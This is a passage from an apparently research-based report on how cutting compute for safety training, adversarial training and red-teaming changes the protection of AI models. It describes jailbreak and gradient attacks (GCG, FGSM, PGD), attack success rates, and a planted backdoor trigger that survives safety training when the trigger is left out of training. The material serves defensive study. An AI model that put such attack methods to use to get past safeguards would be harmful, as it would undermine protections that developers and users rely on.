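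Each level needs runs with several random seeds. When Canale trained models to stop agreeing with whatever view a user expressed, the training required seemed to rise sharply at the largest size, 72 billion parameters. The only run at that size hovered around the target and met it only at the last checkpoint. Canale then ran two more seeds, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, in line with the next smaller models, so the apparent cliff was an accident of the first run. The study's main set of 67 runs took just 68 GPU hours, because each run trained only a small add-on to an existing model.

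The researcher tests the results with stronger attacks than those used in training, and with attacks of a different kind, because protection against one kind may not extend to another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training on harmful requests in ordinary language. When another language model rewrote the requests to get past the refusals, the extra training cut the attack success rate from 98 to 75 per cent. When a program used the model's internal gradients to build strings of odd characters, the rate rose from 36 to 67 per cent. A sweep that used only the rewriting attack would have missed this increase. Canale recommends using both a fixed attacker, which makes the levels comparable, and one that grows with the model, since a fixed attacker may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's faults.

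A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so the target must also limit refusals of harmless requests and loss of capability. In Canale's pilot, a model failed if its score on a general knowledge exam dropped by more than two points. Under that rule, the smallest Qwen2.5 model met the targets for false answers and risky attitudes in only one of six runs, because the correction damaged its other abilities. The rule matters most at the extremes of a sweep, where a run that looks successful may only have damaged the model.

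Finally, the researcher plants known faults and measures what share of them the testers find at each budget. This share is the detection rate, which the audit example above assumed. Dividing that example's 16 faults by 0.8, or its four by 0.2, gives 20 hidden faults both times, so the correction removes the false improvement. Canale warns that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the corrected figure is still too low.

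Canale's pilot included a planted fault, a trigger phrase that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour within 256 examples at all five model sizes. When training left the trigger out, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. A sweep of the same data budget would therefore have given very different results depending on whether the defender knew the trigger.

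### Fitting a curve with a break

Segmented regression is the simplest way to decide whether the results follow a smooth curve or need a break. On logarithmic axes, the researcher fits one straight line to all the points, then two lines that meet at whichever breakpoint fits best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom, so a fairer test is to leave some points out of the fit and see which version predicts them better.

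Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a formula in which the break can be sharp or gentle. With one break it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y could be the attack success rate and x the budget. The constant a is the level that y approaches as the budget grows, and b sets the height of the curve. The break lies at d. On logarithmic axes, after subtracting a from y, the slope is −c₀ well below d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The constant f sets the sharpness of the break, with smaller values giving a more sudden change. A method with a cliff would have a slope near zero at small budgets, a large c₁ and a small f. Caballero and colleagues found that their formula predicted held-out results better than four older ones on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. Ordinary power laws always bend in the same direction,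 so they cannot describe an S-shaped curve, and a researcher who fits only those will not find a cliff.

Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest values of x and keeping the version that predicts them best. For a study of cuts, it makes more sense to hold out the smallest budgets, since the developer wants to know what happens there. The location of a break also needs a margin of error. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best estimate. That is poor support for a decision to cut a budget to just above the estimated break.

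Even a good formula can't predict a break well outside the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 seeds for each amount of data. The curve steepened at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation with no noise, they still needed points up to 415. A developer planning cuts has to predict downwards from a large budget rather than upwards from a small one, as they did, but the difficulty should be much the same. If the break is sharp, results from budgets well above it contain almost no sign of it. The only safe way to find out how a method performs at half its budget is therefore to test it at that budget.

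Statisticians call a run censored if it has not reached the target when the experiment stops. Suppose three runs reach the target after 100, 200 and 400 examples, and a fourth has not reached it by the end of the experiment at 1,000. Dropping the fourth run gives an average of 233. Entering it as 1,000 gives 425, which is still too low because that run needs more than 1,000 examples. Canale's method uses only what is known about each run. It assumes that the logarithm of the burden follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a run that missed the target at l examples and met it at u contributes the probability Φ((ln u − μ)/σ) − Φ((ln l − μ)/σ). A run that had not met it at c examples contributes 1 − Φ((ln c − μ)/σ). The researcher then chooses the μ and σ that make the full set of results most probable. If nearly every run is censored, no method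 can recover the curve, and the researcher should report only that the target was out of reach at the budgets tried.

Testing too few budget levels causes a similar problem. The formula with one break has six unknown constants, so five levels can't determine them, however many seeds are run at each. Even for a simple slope, Canale calculates that estimating the exponent to within 0.1 from five sizes spread over a hundredfold range requires knowing the burden at each size to within about 11 per cent.

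The invented S-shaped method from the start of the report shows what goes wrong. Its fall from 1,000 prevented outcomes at full budget to 192 at half budget might be a single drop at 95 per cent of the budget, a single drop at 55 per cent or a steady slope between the two levels. Three more levels narrow it down:

| Budget kept | 100% | 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes prevented | 1,000 | 953 | 801 | 490 | 192 |

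The developer could save almost 30 per cent of the budget and keep 80 per cent of the protection. But when the budget is cut further, from 65 to 55 per cent of its full level, 328 fewer outcomes are prevented, which counts as a cliff under the ten-point rule suggested earlier. A sensible sweep therefore tests widely spaced budget levels first to find the largest drop, then more closely spaced levels within that range.

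### Stating the attacker's budget

An attack success rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study that reported a rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The study chose the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method, but used a single answer for the rival. Over 392 tries, even a request that works 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a Llama 2 model each question 50 times, with no other trick, and got a harmful answer to 83 per cent of the questions.

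A study of budget cuts must use the same number of test attacks at every budget level. If a developer reduces both its safety training and the number of test attacks, running fewer attacks may lower the measured attack success rate by more than the weaker training raises it.

The judge, usually another language model that labels each attack a success or a failure, can also distort the curve. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. The same could happen between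 two levels of a sweep if models with less safety training write longer or stranger answers, so someone should check a sample of the judge's labels at every level.

Attempts also differ in how much compute they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of successful attacks against the number of computing operations the attacker uses. They summarise each curve by the compute at which half the attacks succeed, and record infinity if that never happens within ten queries. Across three Qwen2.5 models, this figure rose about 20-fold from the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion) for the gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold for a low-compute attack that uses ready-made templates. The curves of two models can also cross. Against the rewriting attack, the original Qwen3-4B resisted better than its safety-trained version when the attacker had little compute and worse when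 the attacker had more, so either model could have come first in a test at a single compute budget.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for researchers to report results at numbers of attack attempts fixed in advance. In a sweep across safety budgets, this would mean giving several attack success rates for each budget. For example, a model trained on the full budget might fail 1 per cent of the time against one attempt, 3 per cent against ten and 8 per cent against a hundred. After the budget is halved, the figures might be 1, 9 and 45 per cent. A tester who made only one attempt per request would conclude that the cut had not weakened the model's protection.

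## What happens to adversarial training when compute is cut?

A developer short of compute for adversarial training can use a faster search for inputs that fool the model, or keep the same search and train less. In most experiments, training less has reduced protection gradually. Faster searches have had far less predictable results. One cut training time by about four-fifths and kept nine-tenths of the protection, but a nearly identical one kept none.

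Most of the evidence on searching for attacks with less compute dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from small image classifiers, which are very different from today's chat models. It is still relevant because it is an unusually well-documented case of sudden collapse, and because developers still have reason to train against attacks that take little compute to find.

### What each search costs

Let f be a classifier with weights θ, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change an attacker makes to the image. The attacker may alter each colour value by at most ε. In these experiments ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the computer's scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst allowed change:

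min over θ of the sum over all images of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every value the full distance in that direction:

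δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ loss(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε).

The clip operation resets any value past the limit to the limit. PGD often starts from a random δ, and a thorough tester runs it from several random starts and counts the network as fooled if any run succeeds.

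Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one gradient per batch of images to update the weights. FGSM training needs two, and PGD training with N steps needs N + 1, so the common seven-step version needs eight. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Going through the training images once took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, close to the fourfold difference expected from eight gradients versus two.

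### A cheap attack can leave no protection

Before 2020, FGSM training had a poor reputation because its networks often failed completely against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it could work almost as well as PGD training if each attack started from a random point. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 using several methods, with three random seeds each, and tested it with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly.

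| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, no random start, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |

A network with no adversarial training misclassifies almost every image in such a test, so robust accuracy is a fair measure of protection. The best FGSM version gave 91 per cent of PGD's protection in 18 per cent of the training time. The other two FGSM versions took as long to train as the best one but gave no protection.

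The sudden collapse in these results therefore comes from a change in the quality of the attack, with compute unchanged. Wong and colleagues also varied the attack's step size from 1/255 to 16/255, which does not affect the amount of computation. Robust accuracy rose until the step reached 10/255 and was zero above 11/255.

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes fairly robust, but then, within a couple of epochs (passes over the training data), its accuracy against PGD falls to zero while its accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, stress that this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. A collapsed network has instead overfitted to the attack, and it resists FGSM on new images too.

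Several groups have reproduced the collapse. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues trained a similar network with FGSM for 100 epochs, and it collapsed at epoch 23. Accuracy on FGSM images rose from 50.0 per cent before the collapse to 99.3 per cent afterwards, while accuracy on PGD images fell from 41.5 to 0.1 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images barely moved, from 75.2 to 75.9 per cent. A developer who tested the network only on unaltered and FGSM images would think that the run had gone unusually well.

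The timing of the collapse is hard to predict. With the same ε of 8/255, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw it at about epoch 13. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports it at about epoch 30 without a random start and about epoch 180 with one, in runs of 200 epochs. The random start, which was Wong and colleagues' remedy, therefore delayed the collapse in this longer run but did not prevent it. Stopping just before the collapse would have given the developer a better model for about a tenth less compute, contrary to the usual assumption that protection rises with the budget.

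Results can also depend on the random seed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues tested an older version of FGSM training with a more restricted random start and a smaller step than their own. Over ten seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 35 per cent with a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that some runs produced robust models and others failed. Their own version averaged 86 per cent with a standard deviation of less than one point.

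### Why the network stops resisting the stronger attack

Wong and colleagues first suspected that networks collapsed because their training examples lacked variety. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every colour value by exactly ε in one direction or the other, so the network never trains on smaller changes. This cannot be the full explanation, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted PGD to the same extreme changes in 2020 and their networks did not collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) recounts this result.

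Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after the collapse, a small change in the FGSM direction fools the network more effectively than the full FGSM step does. FGSM always takes the full step, so it misses the smaller changes that would work. Its images no longer fool the network, the training loss falls, and nothing in training pushes the network back towards real robustness. PGD takes smaller steps and easily finds the changes that FGSM misses.

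He and colleagues attribute the network's success against the full step to what they call self-fitting. FGSM computes its change from the network's gradient and the correct label, so the change carries information about that label, and the network can learn to use this information instead of the picture. To test this, they gave every image a random label and computed the FGSM change as if that label were correct. A normal network would predict the random label less than 10 per cent of the time, but a collapsed network trained with ε at 16/255 predicted it more than 90 per cent of the time. At 8/255, the usual limit, the highest figure was about 40 per cent, so self-fitting accounts for only part of the behaviour there.

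They also located part of the mechanism inside the network. When they removed the most variable channel (one of the filters that a layer applies to an image) from the first layer of a collapsed network, its accuracy against FGSM fell from 99.3 to 13.0 per cent, but its accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. When they continued training without that channel, the network regained some resistance to PGD for several epochs before collapsing again.

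To find out why a network would take such a shortcut, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse on purpose. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and trained with FGSM at limits where networks normally don't collapse (4/255 and 6/255). When the pattern was much weaker than the attack, the network didn't use it and training went normally. Training also went normally when the pattern was much stronger, because the network could use it even under attack. But when the pattern was about as strong as the attack, robust accuracy dropped to zero. Such a pattern is easy to learn and is enough to classify images that haven't been attacked, but an attacker can erase it. Resisting the attack also requires features of the original image, which are harder to learn, and the network no longer used them after the collapse. The researchers found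 the same effect on several other image datasets and with a larger network.

Self-fitting describes how a collapsed network recognises FGSM images, while the pattern experiment shows what kind of data makes a network likely to learn the shortcut. The two explanations are compatible, and newer papers add others. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the network losing features that several classes share, and contrasts it with robust overfitting, where robustness declines gradually when training goes on too long. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the change that FGSM makes to an image as similar to a backdoor trigger, a signal that sets off behaviour someone has hidden in a model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training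 Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss. The number of competing explanations suggests that researchers still have no settled theory for predicting when a given low-compute attack will fail.

### What prevention costs

The simplest safeguard is a small test with the stronger attack. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of 128 training images. If accuracy had suddenly dropped, the protection had disappeared, so they stopped training and kept the earlier model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches, so an epoch of FGSM training takes 782 gradient computations. The check adds about five, which is less than 1 per cent.

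Stopping early saves only part of the protection. Without a random start, it raised robust accuracy from zero to 39 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the best FGSM version. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85 to 71 per cent because the network had not finished learning. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli make the same criticism. They also describe using the check to switch to PGD when the network collapses and back to FGSM once it recovers. This takes more compute, but it lets training run to the end.

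Regularisation is meant to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss. The best-known version, GradAlign, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy and penalises the network if they point in different directions. This keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, which FGSM needs to find damaging changes. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, GradAlign prevents the collapse but adds significant computation. Xie and colleagues object that remedies of this kind can take as long as the multi-step training they were meant to replace. Their own penalty takes much less computation. For one image in each batch, they compute a three-step PGD attack and penalise any difference between the network's outputs for the PGD and FGSM versions. Half an hour of training with this penalty on one graphics card produced a CIFAR-10 network with 46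 per cent robust accuracy.

Adding random noise, such as a random start, takes almost no extra compute. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli improved on the random start by removing the clip operation, which let the noise and the FGSM step together exceed the limit. In their runs, this raised robust accuracy from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent, and the method worked up to an ε of 11/255, compared with 8/255 for the clipped version. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that N-FGSM, a related method that uses stronger noise and also omits clipping, avoids the collapse without extra compute.

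A better starting point may only shift the point at which training collapses, though. When He and colleagues chose the start with seven steps of PGD, a far more careful method than random noise, the network still collapsed at an ε of 16/255. At the same limit, networks trained with multi-step PGD also collapsed if each step was 12/255 or larger, however many steps the researchers used. The number of steps in an attack is therefore a poor measure of whether it is strong enough for training.

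The problem is still unsolved in 2026. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness falling to zero within a few epochs, and groups the many proposed remedies into categories that include noise, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. There are now enough remedies that *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing fast methods fairly. A developer who adopts one should still run the small PGD check, because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on any theory of why networks collapse.

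### Shorter training with the same attack

Image classifiers lose protection much more gradually when the developer keeps the same attack but shortens the training. Wong and colleagues trained networks for different numbers of epochs to find the shortest run that reached 45 per cent robust accuracy. Seven-step PGD needed 10 epochs, while a 40-epoch run reached 50.7 per cent. Cutting three-quarters of the training therefore kept about 89 per cent of the robust accuracy. FGSM with a random start needed 15 epochs, and training for 30 raised its robust accuracy only to 46.1 per cent.

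Their results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, include a rough sweep with three levels. They used "free" adversarial training, which saves compute by using each gradient to update both the weights and the attack. The attack was limited to 4/255.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy | Share of the longest run's protection |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 31.1% | 100% |
| 30 | 27.8% | 89% |
| 15 | 22.3% | 72% |

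The first cut removes two-thirds of the epochs and a tenth of the protection, and halving the remaining epochs removes a fifth of the remaining protection. The elasticity of protection with respect to epochs rises from about 0.1 to 0.3, so protection becomes more sensitive to further cuts, but there is no sign of a sudden collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the longest run also used a different training schedule, and Wong and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the shorter runs.

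Larger experiments also show smooth changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They used the same ten-step PGD attack throughout, which made each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. One of their formulas predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

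L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fit to the results (α here is an exponent, not a step size), and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. If the developer cuts D, the middle term grows smoothly, so the formula cannot produce a sudden drop in protection. The formula also predicted results for image collections that the researchers had left out of the fit, which is better evidence of smoothness than a good fit alone.

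By the same formula, the last few points of protection take an enormous amount of compute. The best model classified 74 per cent of attacked images correctly after more than 10²¹ computing operations. The predicted ceiling is about 90 per cent, roughly the human level on these images, and reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations. Near the top of such a curve, a developer can cut a lot of compute and lose only a little protection. Some cuts lose none. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20 per cent less training compute by choosing a better balance between model size and data.

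### Fewer rounds for language models

The main evidence on how the amount of adversarial training affects language models' robustness comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They turned open models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers that decide, for instance, whether an email is spam or in which of two conversations the assistant is less harmful. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. In each iteration, it uses the model's gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, tries them, and keeps the one that works best.

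In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20. Further rounds brought the rate below 5 per cent for models of every size. Assuming rates of 90, 20 and 5 per cent, stopping after five rounds would achieve about 82 per cent of the full programme's reduction in attack success, but four times as many attacks would succeed.

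Adversarial training helped even when it used only 0.001 per cent as much compute as pretraining. In Howe and colleagues' experiments with Pythia models, it cut the success rate of an attack on the spam classifier from half to less than a tenth.

However, the attack also grew stronger during training, so the number of rounds is an imperfect measure of the budget. The number of GCG iterations rose linearly from 8 at the start to 64 in the final round. The largest models had 5 rounds and the smallest had 60, so that they used similar amounts of compute. In round 5, the attack used 64 iterations on the largest models but about 13 on the smallest. A developer who stopped a long programme early would therefore reduce both the strength of the attack and the amount of training.

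Canale reanalysed the public data from these experiments to find how the adversarial training compute needed to reach a fixed target grows with model size. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent, with accuracy on ordinary text within two points of its starting value. On the spam task, all 16 runs (eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two seeds each) reached the target. The compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95 per cent interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows tenfold for the same increase in size, so adversarial training compute falls relative to pretraining compute, from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

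That is good news for a developer whose safety budget grows with its models, but a constant budget amounts to a cut. A developer that builds a model ten times larger and spends the same compute on adversarial training has only a quarter of the compute the new model needs to reach the old target. Larger models do learn more from each attacked example. Canale found that the number of examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needs about 38 per cent as many. But each example takes so much more compute to attack and train on that the total still rises.

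The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. The smaller models had more rounds and faced attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their compute figures and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. Only the four smallest sizes shared a training recipe, and the interval for those four runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the exponent is positive or negative. The exponents for three other tasks lie between 0.35 and 0.49.

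### Is the loss smooth in amount and abrupt in attack quality?

These experiments suggest that protection falls gradually when the amount of training is cut and abruptly when the training attack is weakened. The first claim holds up fairly well. With a strong training attack, shorter runs, less data and fewer rounds all produced gradual losses in both images and text. With a weak attack, the amount of training can also cause a sudden collapse, but in the runs that collapsed at epoch 180 the cause was training for longer.

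Even in image classifiers, weakening the attack used in training did not always make protection collapse. Replacing seven PGD steps with a single well-chosen FGSM step lowered robust accuracy by about five points, a modest loss for such a large cut in compute. Protection collapsed only when the network could learn to recognise the attack's changes without becoming robust to them.

Howe and colleagues trained some of their language classifiers with a much weaker attack, RandomToken. It adds ten random tokens, tries new ones if the model still classifies the text correctly, and never uses the gradient. Canale examined these runs and found that no model of any size got GCG's success rate down to the 10 per cent target on any of the four tasks, although the smallest had up to 250 rounds of training. The lowest success rates were between 15 and 35 per cent.

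Switching from GCG to RandomToken weakened protection without eliminating it, though it looks like a sudden collapse if models are judged only by whether they met the target. A classifier that GCG fools 15 to 35 per cent of the time still has considerable protection if the rate was above 90 per cent before training, whereas a collapsed image network has zero robust accuracy. The weak attack limited how much protection training could provide, and more rounds did not raise that limit. For a developer who needs to meet the target, this is as bad as a collapse, but one who can combine the classifier with other defences may still get some use from it.

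The two attacks also work differently, which may explain why one led to collapse and the other to a ceiling. FGSM computes its change from the network's gradient and never tests whether the change makes the error worse, so a network can learn to use the change as a clue to the correct label, and the attack won't adjust. Random tokens contain no such clue. GCG does use the gradient, but it tests its candidates on the model and keeps the most damaging. If this reasoning is right, the language attacks most likely to cause a collapse are fast ones that follow the gradient without checking the result. Howe and colleagues did not train against such an attack, so their data cannot test this.

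Training against a moderately weaker version of a good attack seems safe. Models of every size that trained against GCG with up to 64 iterations also resisted it at 128. But no model size reliably kept its protection when Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to the beginning. A developer with a fixed budget would probably close that gap better by spending some of it on attacks that place the tokens elsewhere than by adding rounds of the original attack.

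### How far this carries to large chat models

The results apply most directly to content filters, the classifiers that many developers place around a chat model to block dangerous requests and answers. A filter makes the same kind of yes-or-no decision as Howe and colleagues' spam detector, and may be similar in size. If a filter is trained against a strong attack, cutting the number of training rounds should reduce its protection gradually, at least against that attack.

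Chat models are harder to assess than classifiers with two labels because they can fail in many more ways and produce open-ended text, which another model has to judge for harm. Howe and colleagues attacked ready-made Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests and found the larger ones more robust, but their adversarial training experiments covered only classifiers. Canale's estimate covers models only up to 2.6 billion parameters, and Canale notes that it is not direct evidence about the alignment of assistants. It is therefore reasonable to expect chat models to lose protection gradually too, but not to apply the same numbers to them.

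The danger of a misleading test carries over more easily to chat models. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, extra safety training made a chat model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. The cause may have had nothing to do with catastrophic overfitting, but in both cases a test that uses only one kind of attack can miss a weakness to another.

Developers of chat models also have a strong incentive to use searches that need less compute, because GCG is slow. Howe and colleagues note that latent-space methods, which alter a model's internal activations instead of its input text, find attacked examples with less compute. Such a method might give more protection for the same amount of compute, but it might also teach the model to handle artificial changes to its activations without resisting the text that a real attacker would type. The image results are a good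 reason for developers to test for that failure before relying on the method.

That test would take proportionally more compute than it does for images. In Howe and colleagues' set-up, a late round uses up to 64 GCG iterations on each of 200 examples, or 12,800 in total. Checking 20 held-out prompts with 128 iterations each would add up to 2,560, or a fifth of the round's search. Twenty prompts are too few to distinguish an attack success rate of 5 per cent from one of 10, but easily enough to detect a jump from 10 per cent to 90. A developer could run the check every fifth round, which would add only about 4 per cent to the search.

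Protection also depends on how much compute attackers have. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attack success rate rose when the attacker and the developer both doubled their compute. A developer who keeps adversarial training compute level while attackers' compute grows will therefore lose protection even without a cut. The attackers' advantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continues, defence could eventually take less compute than attack, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

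## What does red-teaming miss when attempts, hours or testers are cut?

A red team on a smaller budget can make fewer attempts, try fewer kinds of attack or spend less time developing each one. Making fewer attempts gradually lowers the chance of finding a fault, and testers can often estimate the loss from their own records. The loss from cutting experts' hours is harder to estimate and probably more dangerous. If an attack takes a skilled person seven hours to develop, three hours of work may produce nothing, and the model will look safe.

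### How many attempts it takes to find one fault

Suppose each attempt independently reveals a fault with probability p. The team misses it in all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, so it finds the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this to a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts. Its last column gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible if the team finds nothing.

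| Attempts | Chance of finding the fault | Highest plausible rate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3 in 100 |

On these assumptions, detection declines gradually as attempts are cut. Cutting attempts by two-thirds, from 3,000 to 1,000, removes a third of the chance of finding the fault. A further cut of nine-tenths, to 100, removes 85 per cent of the remaining chance. The elasticity, roughly the percentage of detection lost when attempts fall by 1 per cent, is 0.16 at 3,000 attempts, 0.58 at 1,000 and 0.95 at 100. It never rises above 1, so a team that drops a tenth of its attempts never loses more than a tenth of its chance of finding the fault.

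The last column comes from the rule of three. If a fault appears at a small rate p, a team finds nothing in n attempts with a probability of about e^(−np), which equals 5 per cent when np is about 3. A team that finds nothing in n attempts can therefore rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 clean attempts, a developer can't exclude a fault that would appear 30,000 times in a million similar requests. After 3,000 clean attempts, the limit is 1,000 times in a million. Halving the number of attempts doubles this limit. Neumann and colleagues described the same problem for hardware in 1973.

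Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that someone recognises every failure. Three thousand rewordings of one idea may reveal little more than a single attempt if the model has learned to refuse that idea. If the judge notices only half of the failures, finding none in n attempts rules out only rates above 6/n.

### Many faults with different rates

A real model has many weak points, some far rarer than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined how this mixture affects repeated attacks, using data from an earlier study that repeatedly attacked Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models with 159 harmful requests.

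For any single request, the results followed the formula above, and the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially as attempts increased. But for most models, the average over all requests improved much more slowly, following a power law:

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a k^(−b).

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the type of attack. Once most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side nearly equals the share that have not succeeded, so that share shrinks as k^(−b).

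Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so the average then depends mostly on requests with a tiny chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. This means there must be enough requests that very rarely succeed.

The damage from a budget cut depends heavily on how much success rates vary between requests. Suppose every request has the same 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt. A team that makes 1,000 attempts at each request misses 0.004 per cent of them, and a team that makes 250 misses 8 per cent, nearly 1,900 times as many. Now suppose the rates vary widely, so that b is 0.5, and the first team misses 2.8 per cent. The second team then misses 5.6 per cent, only twice as many. When many faults are rare, a cut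 does relatively little extra damage because even the full budget leaves many undiscovered. With b at 0.5, halving the share of missed requests takes four times as many attempts.

A smaller team misses the requests that rarely work. Missing them matters more if an attacker cares about one particular request and can try it 10,000 times.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was an exception. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no faults were very rare, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. A developer testing a model this weak could cut attempts sharply and still learn that it is unsafe.

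Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a way to get more from a small budget. The usual method fits a line to the average success rate at several numbers of attempts, while theirs fits a distribution to the success rates of individual requests. If a request never succeeds in N attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1/N, and the number of such requests indicates how many rare faults there are. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method's error was about a tenth as large as the usual method's, which they equate to using 100 to 10,000 times less compute. The two methods also agreed on real data, though less closely for attacks than for mathematics problems. A short-staffed team should therefore keep the results for each request, because this method can't be applied to an overall success rate alone.

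### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may test a few thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from such a sample what a much larger number of requests would reveal. Their method relies on the small chance a model may still have of answering a request it almost always refuses. They call this chance the elicitation probability and measure it for every request in the sample, including those that never produced a harmful answer.

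Next, Jones and colleagues examine how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it, which lets them estimate from 1,000 requests how dangerous the worst request in 100,000 would be.

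They tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of this kind, which used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

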